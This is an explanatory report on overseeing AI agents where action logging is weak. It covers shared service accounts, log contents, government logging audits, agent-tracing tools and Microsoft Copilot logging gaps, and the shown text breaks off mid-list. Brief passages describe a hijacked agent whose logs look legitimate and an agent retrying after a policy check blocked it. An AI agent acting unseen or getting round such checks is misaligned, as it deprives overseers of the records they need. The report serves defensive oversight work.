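# Overseeing AI Agents in Organisations with Weak Action Logging

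## AI agents, credentials and system logs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Organisations use agents to automate routine tasks, look up data, write code and watch for security problems. An agent needs a credential to work inside a computer system. A credential is a password, key, certificate or token that the system accepts as proof of identity, and a valid one lets the agent do anything the associated account can do. The main evidence of what the agent did is the action log, the system's record of each action, with the time, the account and the thing acted on.

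Many systems log few details of what happens on them. Common examples are legacy systems, which are old systems still in use that are hard to change, patch or connect to modern monitoring. When an agent works on such a system and something goes wrong, the organisation needs to know who acted, whether the activity can be stopped, and what happened. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, the organisation can shut off an account without learning which of its users did the damage, or identify the culprit without knowing which files they copied.

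### How a task becomes a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, explains how a program turns that text into actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a specification of its inputs. Given a task, the model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and input values. The organisation's own program reads the request, performs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another request.

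To pay one invoice, the model might request the supplier's record, then the purchase order and then, if the amounts agree, a payment. The organisation's program sends each of these three tool calls to the finance system separately. The later calls depend on what the earlier ones returned, so nobody can list them all in advance.

Unlike an agent, older automation such as a nightly batch job runs the same code every time, and that code limits what the job will do with its credential. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells identity software, argues that agents largely lack this safeguard. An agent works from natural language, and a carefully worded email or document can make almost any action look like a reasonable next step. It is therefore safest to assume that an agent may at some point use any permission its account has, including ones that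 no one had in mind when setting the task.

The organisation's program, not the model, normally holds the credential, often in a configuration file. The finance system receives a request from an account, without the task, the model's output or the name of the person who set the task, unless a developer has built the program to pass them on. The program has each request in full before running it, however little the finance system records. Tools that the model's supplier runs on its own servers are an exception. At Anthropic, these include web search and code execution, and the organisation usually receives the details of what ran only afterwards. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries. Each sub-agent adds a step between the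 person who set the task and the system that is changed.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The cleanest arrangement is to give each agent its own identity. Every log entry under that identity then belongs to that agent, and the organisation can set the identity's permissions to suit the agent's job. Microsoft, for example, lets an agent act through a service identity created for agents, or through its own user account if it needs something such as a mailbox.

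Another route is a service account, a login made for a program instead of a person and often shared by several programs. Okta describes how agents end up on these accounts without anyone really deciding that they should. A team picks an account or a shared key with enough access for the job and stores it in a configuration file, the demonstration works, and the project ships. The log then records what the account did, but not which program was using it at the time or who had asked for the work.

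Some organisations run the agent under an employee's login. The agent then has every permission that employee has, and the log records its actions under the employee's name, even though the employee may never have seen them.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 228 IT and security professionals how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts. Of the respondents, 36% reported a dedicated identity for the agent, 43% a shared or generic service account, and 31% a human user's identity. Another option, chosen by 52%, was an application or workload identity, which belongs to the software the agent runs in and may not be the agent's alone. Twelve per cent were unsure. The figures total well over 100% because several approaches often coexist in one organisation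 (*Who owns AI agent access?*, Help Net Security, 2026).

The survey's exact percentages deserve little weight, because it had only 228 respondents and Aembit, a company that sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. But the finding that shared and borrowed accounts are common practice is easy to believe, because the alternative takes work. Of the respondents, 27% estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for one typical agent takes four days or more, and another 32% did not know.

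Agents that borrow identities also borrow permissions, whether or not those permissions fit the agent's role, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026). Microsoft advises against two common shortcuts, which are to run agents under its ordinary user accounts or its traditional service identities. User accounts assume human sign-in patterns, so access rules written for people do not apply correctly to agents. Traditional service identities require no human sponsor and produce no log entries that mark the actor as an agent. Standards exist for carrying the agent's identity and the person's together, but in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking the public how to tie an agent's action back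 to a human's authorisation.

Even when an agent has its own identity, the logs may not show who directed its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs correctly record the agent's trusted identity but don't show that an attacker was directing it, so the activity looks legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

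### What a log entry contains

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a NIST draft (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), defines an event as any observable occurrence and a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets. Each log entry holds information about one event. NIST's security rules for US federal systems, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, require entries to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved.

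NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2021), first issued in 2006, reproduces an entry from a Windows security log. The entry records event number 517, "The audit log was cleared", at 2:56:40 p.m. on 6 March 2006 on a computer named KENT. It lists the source as the security component of Windows and the outcome as a success. It also names SYSTEM, the operating system's own account, as the primary user and "userk" as the client user, so it preserves both the account that did the work and the account it did the work for. When a person hands a task to an agent on a shared service account, the finance system can normally record only the account that did the work.

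Logins, changes and reads are the most important events for overseeing an agent, and a system can log any of these without the others.

A login entry records when an account opened a session and usually the network address it came from, but not what happened next.

A change entry shows that an account created, altered or deleted something. The most useful entries give the record, the field, the old value and the new value, which is enough to undo the change. Many logs hold less. InterSystems' *Auditing*, the manual for a commercial database, describes an optional setting that logs the text of each database command and the values passed with it. For an update, the log entry includes the new value but normally not the old one. An application can log both values, but only if its developers have programmed it to.

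A read entry shows that an account looked at or copied something without altering it. Reads are the easiest of the three to neglect, and missing read entries are the hardest to make up for later, because reading leaves the data unchanged. Someone who finds an altered bank account number can see that it is wrong, but a payroll file looks the same after it has been copied. Even a logged read may be incomplete. The InterSystems database, for example, can record the text of a query but not the results it returned.

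### Why old systems often record only logins

Logins pass through a few shared points, where software tends to log them already. According to NIST's guide, authentication servers, which check passwords for many systems, typically log each login attempt's origin, username, result and time. Remote-access software does much the same. An organisation can therefore have a decent record of logins to an old finance system even if that system logs nothing itself.

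Changes and reads take place inside the application. NIST points out that often only the application can log them, and that applications vary widely in what they log. Some business software logs which financial records each user opened. Where the original developers left this out, someone has to alter the program, which is by definition hard in a legacy system. Scarfone and Souppaya recall that in 2006 many organisations were only starting to think about log management, so a system designed before then is likely to reflect other priorities.

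The other obstacle is the volume of log entries. InterSystems does not log inserts, updates and deletes automatically because, it says, the entries would be too numerous to be useful and would slow the system down. In its manual's example, opening one patient's information in a medical records program might cause hundreds or thousands of separate database accesses. InterSystems advises having the application write a single entry for the whole event. This is sensible, but it again relies on the application to do the logging.

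Logs can also run out of space. NIST mentions logs that hold only 10,000 events, after which new entries overwrite old ones or logging stops. An agent that made 40 calls a minute, with one entry per call, would fill such a log in four hours and ten minutes. The usual remedy is to copy entries elsewhere before they are lost, but some legacy systems cannot send their logs to another machine. For those, NIST suggests carrying the files across by hand on write-once discs. The federal rule that FedRAMP reproduces requires a retention period for log entries but lets each organisation set its length.

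Not every system follows the "logins only" pattern. The InterSystems database does not log successful logins by default. Once auditing is on, it mostly logs administrative events, such as new user accounts, altered roles, and changes to the security or audit settings. With those defaults, the log would show that someone created a new user but might not show that someone edited a supplier's bank details. An organisation has to check which events its own systems record, because it can't reliably infer this from a system's age or from the fact that a log exists.

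### An invented example: the council's invoice agent

In this invented case, a local council uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent works on the council's finance system through a service account named SVC_FIN. Two automated nightly jobs and four members of staff use the same account. The agent can make up to 40 calls a minute.

The finance system keeps login records for 30 days. For each change, it records the time and the account, but not the old value. It never records reads.

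On day 45 the council discovers that a supplier's bank details were changed at 02:14 on day 3. The change is logged under the account SVC_FIN.

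## What security audits find in ordinary organisations

Systems like the council's are common. Auditors in several countries have found weak logging, ageing equipment and poorly controlled accounts in public bodies, including large ones. The most detailed evidence on logging comes from the US federal government, which set its agencies a graded standard in 2021, audited their progress in 2023 and replaced the standard in 2026.

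### The 2021 federal standard

The standard was a memorandum, M-21-31, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies work. It followed the SolarWinds attack, in which foreign hackers broke into a company whose network management software many agencies used. OMB's acting director, Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities*, ranked types of log by how useful they are for detecting threats, from level 0 for the most useful to level 3 for the least. An agency's tier depended on how far down this ranking its logs went:

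- Tier 0, "not effective": the agency, or any part of it, does not keep all the level 0 logs.
- Tier 1, "basic": it keeps all the level 0 logs. Agencies had until August 2022 to get this far.
- Tier 2, "intermediate": it also keeps the logs at levels 1 and 2. The deadline was February 2023.
- Tier 3, "advanced": it keeps the logs at every level. The deadline was August 2023.

Tier 1 also required accurate timestamps in a common format, automatic copying of logs to a central system, protection against tampering, and an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly. Only tier 3 required agencies to run software that looked for unusual behaviour on every account, including accounts that do not belong to people. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff could use them easily, and a further 18 months in cheaper, slower storage.

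The order of the ranking is sensible for catching intruders but less helpful for overseeing AI agents. Records of credential use sit at level 0, database queries at level 1, the transaction logs of ordinary business applications at level 2, and mainframe logs at level 3. (The ranking is not fully consistent, because a general list at level 0 also mentions application transactions, such as which financial records each user opened.) An agency that worked down the list would therefore collect good evidence of logins first and evidence of what happened inside its mainframes last. Login evidence helps catch intruders because they usually need to steal or misuse a credential, but it is less useful for overseeing an agent, which already has a valid credential and whose login looks normal.

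The memorandum also required each log entry to include times, network addresses, a device identifier and, "where appropriate", the username and command. It did not require entries to identify the person on whose behalf a program was acting, so an agency could meet the standard and still have entries that named only a shared service account.

### What the federal audit found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the agencies' progress between January 2022 and December 2023. It reviewed documents and questionnaire answers and interviewed officials at 24 large agencies, including every cabinet department. Its logging analysis covered 23 of them, leaving out the Department of Defense because the memorandum's deadlines did not apply there.

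All 23 agencies should have reached tier 3 by August 2023, but only the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had done so, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023, GAO-24-105658). No agency was at tier 2, three were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0. The 17 included the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises the rest of the government on logging.

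The result is less dramatic than it looks, because an agency had to meet every requirement of a tier to reach it. An official at one agency told GAO that the agency had completed 98% of the requirements for tier 1 but was still at tier 0. The count therefore gives little indication of how far short agencies fell. The ratings also came from OMB's information, and the memorandum had told agencies to assess themselves, so the count did not come from auditors testing logs one by one.

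Even so, logging lagged behind the agencies' other defences. Sixteen of the 23 had installed attack-detection software on at least 80% of their computers and other devices. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, rated 15 of the 23 at level 4 or 5 out of 5 for incident response. An organisation can have trained staff, a written plan and modern detection tools and still lack the records needed to trace what an account did.

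The agencies' explanations were mostly about money and the volume of log data. Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of log data a day and estimated that full compliance would require collecting 70. Twelve agencies cited gaps in their technology or complicated existing systems, such as legacy ones, and eight cited a lack of staff. One official expected to need a team three times as large to manage and analyse the extra data. Another agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply unless it got enough money to hire contractors.

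Officials at two of the three successful agencies, Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work that had begun before the memorandum, such as merging separate security teams. The third, the National Science Foundation, had worked closely with the supplier of its monitoring software and bought better licences. This suggests that two years was too short for a large organisation starting from scratch, even with a direct order from the White House. A council or mid-sized company that wants to fix its logs before deploying an agent should probably also expect a long project, although it will have far fewer systems to change.

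These figures show compliance in August 2023 with a rule that is no longer in force. There is little sign that the agencies have caught up since. GAO had recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements, and in May 2026 it still listed all 19 recommendations as open. GAO said the agencies had not provided enough evidence to close them, so some may have made partial progress.

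### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026 OMB issued a new memorandum, M-26-14, and rescinded the old one with immediate effect. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), credited the 2021 rules with improving basic capabilities but wrote that some of them, such as keeping huge quantities of logs with no clear use, had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

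The new minimum is much shorter. Agencies must keep each log entry searchable for six months after it is created, and retrievable for a year. Security staff can use searchable data at once, but may first have to prepare retrievable data, for example by moving it out of an archive. Agencies must also synchronise clocks across their networks to a traceable source, so that investigators can put entries from different systems in the right order.

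With the shorter retention period, an agency that discovers an intrusion 14 months after it began may no longer have the logs from the first day, which the old rule required it to keep. Vought warns in his memorandum that attackers can go undetected for a substantial period. But most agencies never met the old rule, and a year of logs that they actually keep is more useful than a requirement for two and a half years that they don't meet. Six months would also be a large improvement for many smaller organisations. The council in the example found the altered bank details on day 45, when its login records from day 3 had already been deleted after 30 days. With six months of searchable logs, it would still have had them.

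In one respect the new baseline is more demanding than its title suggests. At a minimum, agencies must collect logs that let them determine:

- the identity used to perform operations in applications and on systems
- the network addresses that the activity came from and went to
- which items someone accessed, modified or destroyed
- how much data an incident affected, and of what types.

The third item covers reads as well as changes, and the fourth is hard to establish without records of reads. The baseline applies to every information system that an agency owns or operates, or that others run for it, except national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. However, "the identity used" still refers to the account. If the council met this baseline, its log would record that SVC_FIN had opened the supplier's file and changed the bank details, and from which network address.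 It would not necessarily record whether the agent, a nightly job or a member of staff was using SVC_FIN when this happened.

The memorandum also replaced the four tiers with a maturity model that rates each system separately, from level 0 to level 4. The main requirements for coverage and retention follow, with dates counted from the day CISA published its technical guidance.

| Level | Share of the system's hardware and software with the required logs | Retention | Deadline |
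|---|---|---|---|
| 1, initial | at least 50% | retrievable for 6 months | 18 December 2026 |
| 2, intermediate | at least 80% | retrievable for 12 months | 16 February 2027 |
| 3, advanced | at least 90% | searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | 6 July 2027 |
| 4, optimal | at least 95% | searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | none set |

There are further requirements for inventories, alerts and the protection of logs, and a system's weakest score determines its level. The memorandum's minimum is six months of searchable logs, but level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires only three, so an agency could meet every maturity deadline and still fall short of the minimum.

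Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% finished no longer scores zero. The change also makes the old and new results hard to compare. If the figures look much better in 2027 than in 2023, part of the improvement will come from the new scoring.

CISA published its guidance, the *Logging Reference Architecture*, on 20 August 2026, and agencies had until 18 November to submit their logging plans (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*). In early December 2026 the first maturity deadline was still ahead, so the new model had not yet produced results to compare with GAO's.

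One of the guidance's main points is that organisations may not be able to use the logs they collect. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports CISA's warning that a fully connected log source can still be useless in an incident. The data may arrive too late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or consist of summaries that prove inadequate when an analyst starts to investigate. Coverage percentages such as those in the table do not capture most of these faults. A system could count towards the 90% even if its log records only that an account "updated a record".

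### Old systems outside the US government

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, reached similar conclusions in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). In 2024, independent assessors examined 58 critical government IT systems under a scheme called GovAssure. The report found that several basic controls were at low levels of maturity, including response planning, asset management (knowing which equipment and software one has) and protective monitoring (watching systems for signs of trouble). Because outsiders made these assessments, they are in one way stronger evidence than the American tiers. But they covered only critical systems, and departments have many others.

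The audit office also reported that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. Departments had rated 28% of them red, meaning their risks had a high likelihood and impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*. As in the US, staffing was part of the problem. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reported that one in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

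The South Australian Auditor-General's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) is more informative than a count of 228 systems because it also gives the total number of systems. The auditor surveyed 18 state agencies in 2025 and chose ten for closer review. In those ten, 195 of 812 applications (24%) were legacy systems, as were 168 of 1,026 databases (16%) and 5,736 of 11,602 hardware devices (49%). Agencies keep such systems because replacing them is too costly, risky or difficult.

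An agent that works across several departments of an organisation like these will probably meet at least one legacy application. The South Australian percentages show how often an organisation may have to work around a system it cannot easily change. They do not measure logging, and legacy systems do not always have poor logs. IDM's *Ageing Systems Leave SA Agencies Exposed, Audit Finds* reports that some agencies did not have complete lists of their equipment, so the true shares could differ from the reported ones, and those agencies may not be collecting logs from machines missing from their lists.

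### Accounts that nobody is looking after

Besides logs, auditors check who has access to systems. They regularly find accounts that should have been closed or that have more permissions than their users need.

The New South Wales auditor's 2025 report covered 26 of the state's largest public bodies. Four had granted access to systems without proper approval, and five were slow to remove the access of people who had left, according to IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector*. iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review* describes more serious failures with privileged accounts, which have wide powers such as changing settings or creating other users. Nine of the 26 agencies in that review neither restricted nor monitored these accounts. One of the nine had still not removed a former user's access after two years, despite repeated requests. At another agency, an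 unknown person or bot kept trying to get into privileged accounts until the system locked them. The agency never investigated who was behind the attempts.

The Queensland Audit Office reports many of the same faults. Its most common findings are late removal of access when people leave, dormant accounts (unused but still working), weak passwords and sign-in methods, and too little restriction or monitoring of users with elevated access. These problems tend to persist. According to *Information systems 2025* (2025), the office made no new recommendations in its 2024 report on state entities and instead drew attention to the previous year's recommendations that still needed action.

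The Queensland auditors also found that most public bodies there generally have effective controls over the systems they use for financial reporting. These systems may be better controlled because auditors examine them so often. This is relevant to the council because its agent works in a finance system. But a financial auditor mainly needs to know whether the accounts are reliable. A system can pass a financial audit without recording who read a supplier's file, or which of several programs was using a service account.

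Results were worse in South Africa, where the Auditor-General rated IT controls as problematic at around 72% of the institutions assessed and found that more of them had got worse than had improved, according to The Citizen's *State spends billions but IT systems still failing*. User access was among the weak areas. Each country's auditors use their own definitions and samples, so the percentages can't be used to rank countries. But the audits all found that organisations are fairly good at opening accounts and much worse at reviewing and closing them.

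That habit creates a risk when organisations adopt agents, since teams often put them on existing accounts. In an organisation with dormant and over-powerful accounts, no one will have reviewed some of the available accounts for years. An agent on one of the unmonitored privileged accounts in New South Wales could change settings or create users. Agents' accounts may also be harder to close than employees'. When an employee leaves, the personnel department at least knows, whereas an agent project can gradually be abandoned while its key stays in a configuration file.

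### How far the findings apply to AI agents

None of these audits set out to measure how well organisations oversee AI agents. GAO finished its work in 2023, before agents were in wide use, and the British assessments date from 2024. The Australian reports are more recent, but their findings on access mainly concern employees, former employees and administrators. The audits show the conditions under which an agent would operate, but not how often agents have caused harm under them or whether organisations take more care with agents than with staff.

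Evidence about agents themselves comes mainly from surveys, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, in which 43% of respondents reported agents on shared or generic service accounts. The sample was small and Aembit sponsored the survey. Even without those problems, it would be weaker evidence than an audit, because an auditor can ask for a list of accounts and check it, while a survey records only what respondents believed or were willing to say. Respondents may also work in organisations that pay more attention to agent security than most, in which case the practice could be more common than the survey suggests.

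The two kinds of evidence cannot reliably be combined to estimate how many organisations have both problems, for example by multiplying the 43% by the share of federal agencies at tier 0. The figures come from different organisations in different years, and the two problems are probably linked, since a body that lacks the staff to manage its logs is likely to lack the staff to set up separate identities.

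The audits also cover public bodies much more thoroughly than private firms, because public auditors name the organisations in their published findings and companies rarely publish their internal security audits. Government agencies have tight budgets and many old systems, which could make their logging worse than average. But the US agencies were under a direct order to improve, with deadlines and outside scrutiny, and most companies have no equivalent. There is no good reason to assume that a typical firm has better logs than these agencies did.

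An organisation can test its own systems instead of relying on averages. Zorz notes that CISA's guidance includes two sets of checks that anyone can use. One covers the design of a logging plan. The other covers whether the plan works in practice, including whether the data is timely and detailed enough and whether anyone would notice if logging got worse. For an agent, a simple version is to pick a few actions it is known to have taken, some from yesterday and some from two months ago, and ask a colleague to find them using only the logs. The council could have done this in an afternoon. It would have found the changes under SVC_FIN, no trace of any reads, and no login records more than 30 days old.

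## Recording what an agent does

The council might also find records of the altered bank details outside the finance system's log. Suppose the agent made the change at 02:14. Its request passed through several layers of software and equipment before reaching the supplier's file, and each layer could have recorded a different part of what happened.

### Where one request can leave a record

The request starts in the agent software, the program that calls the model and runs its tool calls. Developers can attach a tracing tool to this program. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for agents, such tools capture prompts, tool calls and the order of events for debugging and monitoring. For the bank change, a good trace would include the invoice the agent was working on, the request with the new account number, and the finance system's reply. No other layer is likely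 to record as much, but the trace covers only what the agent software itself handles. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command (an instruction to the operating system) can set off activity that the trace doesn't record. The trace shows that the command ran, but not which files it changed or which other programs it started. This gap matters a great deal for an agent that writes and runs its own scripts, but little for an invoice agent that can only fill in the finance system's forms.

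The model's supplier receives much of the same material, including the request to change the bank details and, one step later, the reported result. The supplier cannot see the finance system, so if the agent software wrongly reports a success, the supplier's copy contains the same mistake. The contract determines how long the supplier keeps the text and whether the customer can get it back.

Central records of AI use can also lack the text of prompts. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, describes entries in Microsoft's compliance software that list the user, time, application and files but not the prompt. Either the text never reached the software or the person viewing the entry lacks permission to read it.

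The operating system on the agent's machine can record every file opened, program started and network connection made, including those that a shell command triggers, but not the reason for these actions. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor at this level cannot distinguish an agent writing an ordinary data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

The identity system checks the credential and records the sign-in. Some identity systems now do this well for agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) reports that Microsoft's identities for agents come with named owners, sign-in logs and a risk score, though customers may need an extra licence for the monitoring features. The council's agent signs in under a shared account and may stay signed in for days, so the identity system might have no entry near 02:14.

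Network equipment can record which machine contacted the finance server, when, and how much data passed between them. Encryption normally hides the content. Some old systems do not encrypt their traffic, and in that case a recorder on the network could capture the entire request. (So could an intruder.)

Only the finance application handles the request as a change to a supplier's bank details, and the council's log of that application records little detail. Beneath the application, the database stores the new account number in a table. If detailed logging is on, the database log may contain the command and the new value. But many applications connect to their database through a single technical login, so the database log might not even name SVC_FIN.

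### Joining the layers together

Even with good records at several layers, the council would need to work out which entries belong to the same action. For example, the trace might show a request at 02:14:07 and the finance log might show a change at 02:14:09. These entries are easy to match if the clocks agree and nothing else was happening.

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to make such matches automatically on the agent's machine. It reads the traffic between agent and model at the point where the machine encrypts and decrypts it, and separately records what the operating system does. It then links the two records using three clues: which program started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply appears in the action. AgentSight requires no changes to the agent, and slowed it by 2.9% on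 average across three programming tasks.

These clues fail when the effect comes much later. Suppose the invoice agent saved a file of supplier updates at 17:00, and one of the nightly jobs loaded it at 02:14. The agent's trace would show a saved file, and the finance log would show a change made nine hours later by a job the agent never started. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of case by attaching a label to each file the agent writes. Any program that later opens the file picks up the label, which leads back to the model exchange that produced the file. In one test, the tool traced a malicious scheduled task to the exchange in which the agent had created it. In another, it linked an instruction planted in one session to a command that ran in a later one. The tool slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8%.

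Those two cases are the only evidence that the labels work, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. The labels also exist only on a single Linux machine. If the council's nightly job runs on another server, as it well might, the file would arrive there without its labels.

Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that network, identity, device and data controls each approve a request on partial information, so a series of permitted steps can add up to something nobody authorised. Records have the same weakness. The council could have an accurate entry at every layer but none connecting the bank change with the invoice that prompted it.

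### What an auditor needs from the record

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe five dimensions of a record and argue that all five are needed to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The table applies each dimension to the council's finance log, assuming the log is an ordinary file that an administrator can edit.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | The council's finance log |
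|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Changes without old values; no reads |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | No refused attempts, retries or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Depends on the rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | An account with seven users |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | No protection against editing |

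Lifecycle coverage is probably the least familiar of these. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent had tried again with different content, and that a person had approved the second attempt. Without a record of these steps, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the check. A missing approval entry may also mean either that nobody approved the action or that the system does not log approvals, and this ambiguity is still unresolved.

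For action recoverability, Nian and colleagues define two measures. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that left anything at all in the record. Record fidelity is the share of the necessary details that the record preserves, averaged over the actions it covers:

- action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions
- record fidelity = average, over the recorded actions, of (necessary fields recorded ÷ necessary fields)

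Suppose the invoice agent took ten relevant actions in the finance system that night, opening four records and making six changes. The log records only the changes, so coverage is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. To reconstruct a change, the council needs five fields: the time, the account, the item changed, the old value and the new value. Each entry has only the first three, so fidelity is 3 ÷ 5, also 0.6.

Both figures overstate how complete the log is. If all ten actions need five fields each, the council has 18 of the 50 fields it needs, or 36%. It would also be a mistake to quote one figure without the other, because a system that logged only the time and the account for all ten actions would have perfect coverage but a fidelity of 0.4.

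The council cannot calculate coverage from the log alone, because the log does not show how many actions went unrecorded. It needs an independent count of the agent's actions, either from the agent's trace or from a test with a known set of actions.

### How one missing field can defeat a whole log

Nian and colleagues consider only policy rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. An auditor who checks such a rule against the record will find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to tell. The paper's central proposition is that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the record cannot show whether the agent complied, however many events the system has logged.

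Checking whether an agent followed a rule requires every field the rule depends on. If one of those fields is missing from all the relevant log entries, combining the entries won't supply it, and neither will collecting more entries of the same kind.

Suppose the council requires a finance officer to approve any change to a supplier's bank details before it is made. The finance system has no field for approvals, so the log doesn't show whether an officer approved the change at 02:14, or any other change. An email from the officer might show that the change was approved, but someone would have to find the email and match it to the log entry.

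Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. It is close to true by definition, since they count a field as required only if the rule cannot be decided without it. In practice, whether a field is needed can depend on the particular change. If the council's rule were that changes need approval and must be made in office hours, the time of 02:14 would be enough to prove a violation, and the missing approval would matter only for changes made during the day.

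The proposition is still useful for planning, because it lets an organisation test its log against its rules before the agent has done anything. The council might have four rules:

- No one may change bank details at night.
- No account may make more than 40 changes a minute.
- The agent may not open payroll records.
- A finance officer must approve every change to bank details.

The log is enough to determine whether the agent followed the first two rules. It is not enough for the third, because the system does not log reads, or for the fourth, because it does not log approvals. Nian and colleagues define a record's policy decidability rate as the share of rules that can be checked from it, which here is 0.5. Adding an approval field would raise the rate to 0.75, while doubling the retention period would not change it.

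The framework works better as a set of questions than as a scoring system. Nian and colleagues don't say what scores are good enough, and they have not yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed agent. The framework also does not cover rules that require judgement, such as a ban on revealing anything that could identify a customer.

### Two modern products with gaps in their logs

New software can also fail to log actions. In 2025 researchers found gaps in the logs of two Microsoft products. One was in the record of files an AI assistant had read, and the other was in the record of changes to agents' settings.

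Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's documents for an employee. Its audit log is supposed to show which files it opened and for whom. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot could summarise a document for a user without the log showing that it had read the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* recounts that Korman found the fault by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. Employees may therefore also have caused missing entries without meaning to.

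Korman reported the fault at once, and Microsoft completed its fix on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", and did not issue a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue that security teams follow. Microsoft first explained that customers did not need to take any action, and later that only critical flaws in this type of product qualified for a number. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same outline, but its only source is Pistachio's account. Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already described the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*.

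The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, found no report of direct harm. That is weak reassurance, because the missing log entries are the ones that would have revealed harm. The fix cannot restore them, so an organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 cannot rely on this log to show that nobody read a particular file. This could matter in a lawsuit, or to a hospital that must account for access to patients' records. Because Microsoft did not notify its customers, many may not know they have this problem.

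The second product was Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own agents. Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot Studio logged administrative changes by default. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test of this claim by Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Testers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log for the entries. On 29 August 2025 they found that four kinds of event were missing: changes to how users sign in to an agent, changes to the logging of its conversations, sharing the agent with other users, and publishing a new version.

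An employee with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent's data to anonymous outsiders and turned off the record of its conversations, and the security team would have had no log entry for either change. Knowles does not report that anyone did this. The team could still have used sign-in records to see who was using Copilot Studio at the time, which would have narrowed an investigation but not settled it.

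Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and corrected it by 5 October. On 15 October Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared in the log. In November the log was again missing two of them, the changes to sign-in and to conversation logging, which an intruder would have most reason to hide. Microsoft prepared another fix for mid-January 2026, and after that one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing it when Knowles published the findings on 10 March.

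A single test can miss an intermittent logging fault. If a system logs an event only half the time, one trial has a 50% chance of catching the fault, and five trials have about a 97% chance. Organisations that test their logs should repeat each action several times, and run the tests again after the supplier updates the product.

### A checkpoint in front of the old system

Customers could not repair either Microsoft product themselves, and the council cannot easily change its finance system. But an organisation can keep its own record of what its agent sends without changing the systems the agent uses. It does this with a checkpoint, a program between the agent and those systems that checks and records each request before passing it on.

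At the council, a checkpoint would work as follows:

1. The council creates a new account on the finance system and gives its credential to the checkpoint. The agent never receives it.
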